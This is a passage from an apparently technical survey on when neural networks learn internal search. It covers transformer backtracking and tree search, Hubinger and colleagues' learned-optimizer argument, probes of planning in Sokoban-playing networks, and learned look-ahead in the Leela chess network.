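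Training on trees of depth 1 teaches the agent to leave a wrong leaf and to avoid repeating a choice. At this stage, its success rate falls by roughly a factor of k with each extra level, because it hasn't learned to go back up from an inner node whose children have all failed. Further training on trees of depth 2 teaches it to do so, and it then succeeds on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit L. The bound on the training time grows as kᴸ. Experiments with three children per node tested the trained agent on trees up to depth 4, and the results agreed with the theory.

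The agent had no demonstrations, but the rules of the task leave it little choice of algorithm. An episode fails if the agent repeats an action at the same node, so an agent that leaves a branch too early can never re-enter it. This means only depth-first search succeeds every time. The network's design also fixes what kind of information each head reads. The theorem therefore shows that reward alone can teach a suitable network to backtrack, but not that a standard transformer would choose depth-first search if several methods worked.

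### Searching an unknown tree with noisy feedback

Many search problems give some indication of which branches are promising. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used trees in which each visited node reveals its children and a noisy estimate of its value. The network chooses which unvisited node to explore next and can jump to a different branch at any time.

They prove that a three-layer transformer can exactly carry out two simple strategies, choosing an unvisited node at random and choosing the unvisited node whose parent has the highest estimate. Twelve layers are enough for strategies that walk down from the root each time, including UCT, a rule from game-playing programs that balances promising branches against little-explored ones. The vectors get longer with the number of steps allowed. For 50 steps on a binary tree, they have 110 numbers in the three-layer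 network and 726 in the twelve-layer one. The proofs use an idealized transformer that can attend to a single token exactly, and they don't cover training.

Kim and colleagues separately trained eight-layer transformers to imitate recorded runs of these strategies. The networks found rewards about as often as the originals. They also gave similar probabilities to the possible next nodes for the simple strategies, but the probabilities differed considerably for the strategies that walk down from the root. One likely reason is that the recordings contained only the node finally chosen, so the network had to compute the whole walk in one step, whereas the theoretical construction writes it out. The networks handled somewhat longer searches and deeper trees than in training, but performed worse as the difference grew.

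The last experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, to find a target academic paper by moving between related papers. The training data were searches by a stronger model guided by UCT. The table shows how often each version found the target, with an uncertainty of about 7 to 8 points.

| Who chooses the next paper | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
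| The model itself | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| UCT | 28.6% | 54.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that targeted training makes the model better at searching. But the gain is just as large when UCT makes the choices, so most of it probably comes from better estimates of which papers are close to the target.

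## When a network without planning parts should be expected to learn search

The transformers in the previous section trained on explicit search problems, such as finding a path to a goal in a graph. An agent that learns a game from its score isn't told to search, and it might do well with or without searching. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training produces a learned optimizer, a network that searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective it represents. They note that a system can get good results without being an optimizer, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

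Algorithmic alignment suggests an argument about when search will appear:

1. Networks learn soonest the procedures that split into a few modules, each easy to learn.
2. A particular search procedure splits that way in a particular architecture.
3. The task rewards this procedure more than it rewards memory or rules of thumb.
4. Gradient descent can find the procedure from outcomes alone.

If all four premises hold, the network should learn to search even though search isn't built into it. XLVIN can't be used to test this argument because its search is built in.

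### What supports each premise

The first premise resembles the sample-complexity theorem of Xu and colleagues but claims more. The argument requires comparing several procedures within the same network. The theorem assumes labels for every step and doesn't determine which of two well-matched procedures the network will learn, and the monster game left that question open. Experiments do support the weaker claim that accuracy rises faster with more examples when the network suits some algorithm for the task.

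Whether the second premise holds is a mathematical question for each pair of procedure and architecture. Researchers have settled several cases, including Bellman-Ford in a message-passing network and path merging and depth-first search in transformers, by writing down weights that carry out the procedure. Such a construction shows that the procedure fits the architecture, but the modules may still be hard to learn. For example, the transformers Kim and colleagues trained to imitate the search rule UCT matched its choices only loosely.

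For the third premise, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. An environment contains N different situations, each of which requires its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of options still under consideration. It can spend f(x) of these bits on building a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation the network meets. The rest goes into ready-made advice, which training has to divide among all N situations. Each situation then receives

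$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 5x². With 10 situations, the best division gives each situation 99.5 bits of ready-made advice and 1 bit of search. With 100 situations, it gives each one 5 bits of advice and 10 bits of search. The best amount of search therefore rises with the number of situations. Algorithmic alignment should lower f, because a well-matched architecture should make a search easier to build. Halving f doubles the best amount of search in both cases. The link between alignment and f is an inference, and the model itself is conjecture. The model assumes that the situations have nothing in common, so it leaves out rules of thumb that work in many situations.

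Experiments on small graphs support the third premise more directly. Saparov et al. and Ye et al. found that transformers learned to trace long connections reliably only when the training graphs rewarded this more than shortcuts.

The fourth premise doesn't follow from the other three, and it has been proved only for narrow cases, such as following a chain or exploring a tree in which depth-first search is the only reliable method. Mohsenvand's network for optimal search trees could represent the algorithm but didn't learn it when trained on answers alone. So a structural match isn't sufficient in practice, even though the theorem shows that it is when every step has a label.

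### Predictions for four architectures

Matching procedures to architectures makes the argument testable. The table compares path merging and depth-first search with local value propagation and enumeration. Local value propagation passes estimates between neighbouring positions, as value iteration does on a map. Enumeration generates complete candidates and judges each one.

The entries give the expected order of learning on a task that rewards search. A dagger marks an inference from the network's structure that has not been directly proved or tested.

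| Architecture | Local value propagation | Path merging | Depth-first search with backtracking | Enumeration of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, with separate weights in each layer | Later, and only as far as its layers reach † | Unlikely † | Unlikely † | A few candidates at most † |
| Convolutional recurrent | Early † | Late † | Late † | Unlikely † |
| Fixed-depth transformer | Later than merging † | Early on small graphs | Short searches only † | A few candidates at most † |
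| Transformer writing out steps | Possible, but long † | Seldom needed † | Early, given worked traces or easy examples | One at a time, if it can judge them † |

A convolutional recurrent network applies the same small set of weights at every position and every step. Value propagation on a map repeats one local update in the same way, so the network has to learn that update only once. A feedforward network could also propagate values, but it has to learn the update separately in every layer. Path merging requires a position to read the record of a distant position that depends on the input, and a small convolution can't reach that far.

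As the previous section explains, merging suits a transformer that answers at once, and depth-first search suits one that writes out its steps. Enumeration needs room for every candidate, but the first three architectures have only a fixed amount.

The results on agents that play Sokoban and chess came before this table, so agreement with them can't count as a successful prediction. New experiments could still contradict the table. Researchers could, for example, add pairs of squares to a Sokoban board that transport a box from one side to the other. The table implies that a convolutional recurrent network should learn to plan through these pairs later than through ordinary squares, while a transformer should have less trouble. If both kinds of network learned to do this equally fast, the structural explanation would be much weaker.

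### Which networks learn Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network with no planning parts could learn such a game from reward. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a vector for every square of the board and updates it from the neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

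They compared the DRC with ordinary networks and with networks designed for planning, including the Value Iteration Network (VIN) and ATreeC. The flat LSTM in the table has the same number of layers and repeats as the DRC, but doesn't keep a separate vector for each square. Gridworld is a navigation task on a 32 × 32 map with obstacles. The table shows the percentage of levels solved after a given number of training steps.

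| Network | Gridworld, 1 million | Gridworld, 10 million | Sokoban, 20 million | Sokoban, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | 30 | 99 | 80 | 99 |
| VIN | 80 | 97 | 12 | 56 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 90 | 25 | 92 |
| ResNet | – | – | 14 | 96 |
| Flat LSTM | – | – | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | – | – | 1 | 57 |

In Gridworld, each square is a subproblem of value iteration, and VIN has a place for each square. VIN learned fastest at first, as the first premise predicts, even though it had far fewer parameters than the others. The DRC later slightly overtook it.

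VIN's built-in algorithm fits Sokoban much less well. The best next push depends on where all the boxes are, so exact value iteration would need a value for every arrangement of the board. With 64 open squares, four boxes and the agent, there are about 38 million arrangements, but VIN stores values only for squares. Its low score is therefore consistent with the rule that a network's storage must match the subproblems. Guez and colleagues also had to add an encoder and an attention module to apply VIN to Sokoban, so a poor adaptation may explain part of the result.

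The contrast between the DRC and the flat LSTM is better evidence for the importance of structure. Both are recurrent and general-purpose, but only the DRC keeps a separate state for each square. The DRC also benefited from extra computation, solving about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They found no such gain for a flat LSTM.

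However, longer training made up for much of the mismatch. The DRC led the ResNet by 66 percentage points after 20 million steps and by 3 points after a billion. Larger networks can also narrow the gap. A DRC with nine separate layers learned medium levels more slowly than the version that runs three layers three times, but finished ahead, with 94% against 91.5%. In these experiments, a network's structure was a better predictor of how soon it learned than of what it could eventually do.

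### The plan inside the Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues expected the DRC to store a plan square by square, because Sokoban's rules are local and the network keeps a vector for every square. This is the closest the Sokoban work comes to a structural prediction, since they derived the plan's form from the architecture and then tested for it.

They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. One set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Probes that read only the network's vector at a single square, with just 160 parameters each, did far better than probes that read the board itself.

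Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stored its plan as a list of future actions. They used probes with 10,240 parameters to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from the network's state across the whole board. These probes did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. The plan is evidently a map of arrows, which suits a network that performs the same computation at every square.

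To test whether the network used the map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When the agent had two routes, it took the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. When a box had two routes, the intervention worked in 56% of cases in the first layer and 81% in the third, compared with 32% and 4% for random vectors.

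The plans also appeared at about the same time as the benefit from extra thinking. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels that copy solved when given extra time to think. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) similarly found that the benefit emerged within 70 million steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra time.

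Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the procedure to the weights of another DRC. They found that the arrows sit in particular channels, each of which holds one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network builds its plan as follows:

1. The encoder, which processes the image of the board, activates a few squares next to boxes and targets.
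2. Small sets of convolution weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles create negative values. The same weights carry these values back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over.
4. Where several directions compete on one square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.

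Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by deleting what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Deleting the contents of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while deleting those of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since deleting the contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

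### Whether the procedure suits the architecture

The Sokoban network runs a form of local value propagation, the procedure listed in the table for convolutional recurrent networks. It extends activations to neighbouring squares and keeps the strongest direction, which is close to value iteration. Nine convolutional layers run before each move, so activations can spread only about nine squares per move. This limit helps explain why extra time improves the plans.

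The network handles distance differently from standard value iteration, which gives longer routes lower values. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels don't record a plan's length, although the reward includes a penalty for every step. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. On a map where every step has the same penalty, choosing the first route to connect can replace adding up the penalties. Bellman-Ford also first reaches a square k steps away in round k.

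You couldn't predict from the table that the network would search from both ends, which roughly halves the number of rounds, as it does in the monster game. Researchers could identify the general kind of procedure from structural arguments, but they had to look inside the network to learn the details.

The procedure suits the architecture better than it suits Sokoban, because it finds routes for individual boxes rather than values for the 38 million arrangements. Taufeeque and colleagues found that separate long-term channels let the network keep plans for two boxes that cross the same square at different times. With such additions, planning routes for individual boxes works on most levels, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

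Planning doesn't require a convolutional recurrent structure either. Bush and colleagues applied their method to a ResNet with 24 blocks, which has separate weights in each block and carries no state from one move to the next. Probes for box movements became more accurate over roughly the first ten blocks, and probes for the agent's movements over the first sixteen. In two of four example levels, the decoded plan was complete by the tenth block. This evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that a deep feedforward network can learn to extend paths layer by layer, as the table allows.

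Both kinds of network are convolutional, and Sokoban takes place on a grid with local rules. This match between the grid and the convolution may account for much of the success in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also studied a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent through a maze. They could decode squares that the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they were less certain which concepts the network used.

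### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a built-in tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares. The input helps somewhat by also describing which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move.

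The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board, then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered board into its computation for the original. In layer 10, copying the values for the destination square of the third move (the first player's second turn) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

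Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero cut the correct move's log odds by over 1.5. A probe predicted the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

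Search compares several lines of play, so looking ahead along one line is not enough to count as search. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence of such comparison from 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found effects of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to decode and the pattern varied greatly between types of position. The opponent's moves had no significant direct effect when they went to squares that no other move in the line used, so the experiments don't show that the network weighs the opponent's possible replies.

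These results don't show whether the network merges paths, as the table predicts for a fixed-depth transformer. Merging could cover seven moves in three layers, but a network that added one move per layer could also cover them within 15 layers. Researchers could test this by measuring how many moves ahead the network has computed by each layer. Merging would roughly double that number at each stage, while step-by-step extension would increase it by a constant amount. Path merging also suits chess poorly, because each move changes which other moves are legal.

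Leela is a weak test of learning from outcomes alone because its network learned to predict how often an earlier version's tree search had visited each move. These visit counts reflect the search's conclusions but not its steps, so they help the network more than a game's result would, but less than hints would. The Sokoban networks learned only from reward, so they are the stronger evidence for the fourth premise.

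A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) decoded Leela's preferred move after every layer and collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela had solved at an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move.

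Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, and tested this by shifting the network's internal values to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The change recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, similar steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network then failed some puzzles it had solved before.

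The training objective would have favoured the correct moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. They think such positions probably never occurred in training, where playing safe is usually sensible. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues leaves out rules like playing safe, which apply to many situations at once. The third premise must therefore be about situations that occur in training. Even a network that has learned to look ahead may end up following a rule of thumb.

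### Algorithmic range and reachability

Hubinger and colleagues name several properties of a training method that affect whether it produces a learned optimizer. Two of them, algorithmic range and reachability, correspond closely to the second and fourth premises. *Modeling risks from learned optimization* defines algorithmic range as the extent to which learned optimizers exist among the possible models, and reachability as how easily training finds one.

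Algorithmic range differs from the number of functions a model can represent. A lookup table with an entry for every input can represent any function of those inputs, but it can't run a search. Algorithmic alignment refines this idea to cover which search procedures an architecture can run and how hard their modules are to learn. Two architectures that both contain a learned optimizer can still differ in these ways.

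Gradient descent can learn a procedure only if most of the steps toward it improve the network. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it helps at all. Local value propagation seems to avoid this problem, because weights that extend a path by one square already help with boxes near their targets, and each further improvement makes more levels solvable. Enumeration seems harder to learn, since generating candidates is of little use without a way to judge them. Both claims are inferences from how the procedures work, but some results on Sokoban support the one about value propagation.

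Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. The networks trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set provides a natural curriculum, with enough easy levels for the agent to progress to harder ones. Variety may therefore favour search in two ways, by making memorized advice less useful and by supplying easy cases from which search can develop. The second is consistent with the proofs and experiments of Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which transformers needed some easy examples.

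Another condition is the ability to store intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues expected networks with this ability, such as recurrent networks, to favour learned optimizers. The DRC fits this expectation, but the flat LSTM is also recurrent and did much worse, while the ResNet seems to plan without carrying any state between moves. Recurrence may therefore matter less than what a network can store and where.

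Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC is a learned optimizer because it searches for plans and uses a learned measure of value to choose among them. The search is well established, but the objective is less clear, because the same activations represent the routes and their strength, and the preference for short routes comes from the race between them. The DRC might not qualify under a strict reading of the definition, which requires a separate objective that the network uses. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

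### From a given graph to candidates of one's own

Dynamic programming is efficient because it doesn't examine every plan. An agent with four possible moves has about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves, but value iteration on a 64-square map stores only 64 values, because all sequences that end on the same square share one entry. The Sokoban network benefits from the same efficiency. The board and rules already define the squares and four directions, so the network only has to learn how to connect them.

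Many problems have no such map. To write a computer program or a mathematical proof, a system has to generate its own candidates, judge them and decide which to develop further. Two unfinished proofs rarely lead to the same state, so the system can't save work by merging them as value iteration does. Neural Exhaustive Search examines every candidate only because Xu and colleagues built the enumeration into it.

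Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of search, but the Sokoban evidence concerns only the first, so extending it to the second is conjecture. Among the four architectures, a transformer that writes out its steps is the most plausible candidate for learning the second kind, since it can write as many attempts as its text length allows. Algorithmic alignment is less useful here because its measure depends on the hardest module, and judging whether an unfinished proof is promising can be nearly as hard as finding the proof. Even a simple loop of proposing and checking would then count as a poor match, and whether the network learned to search would depend mainly on how well it learned to judge.
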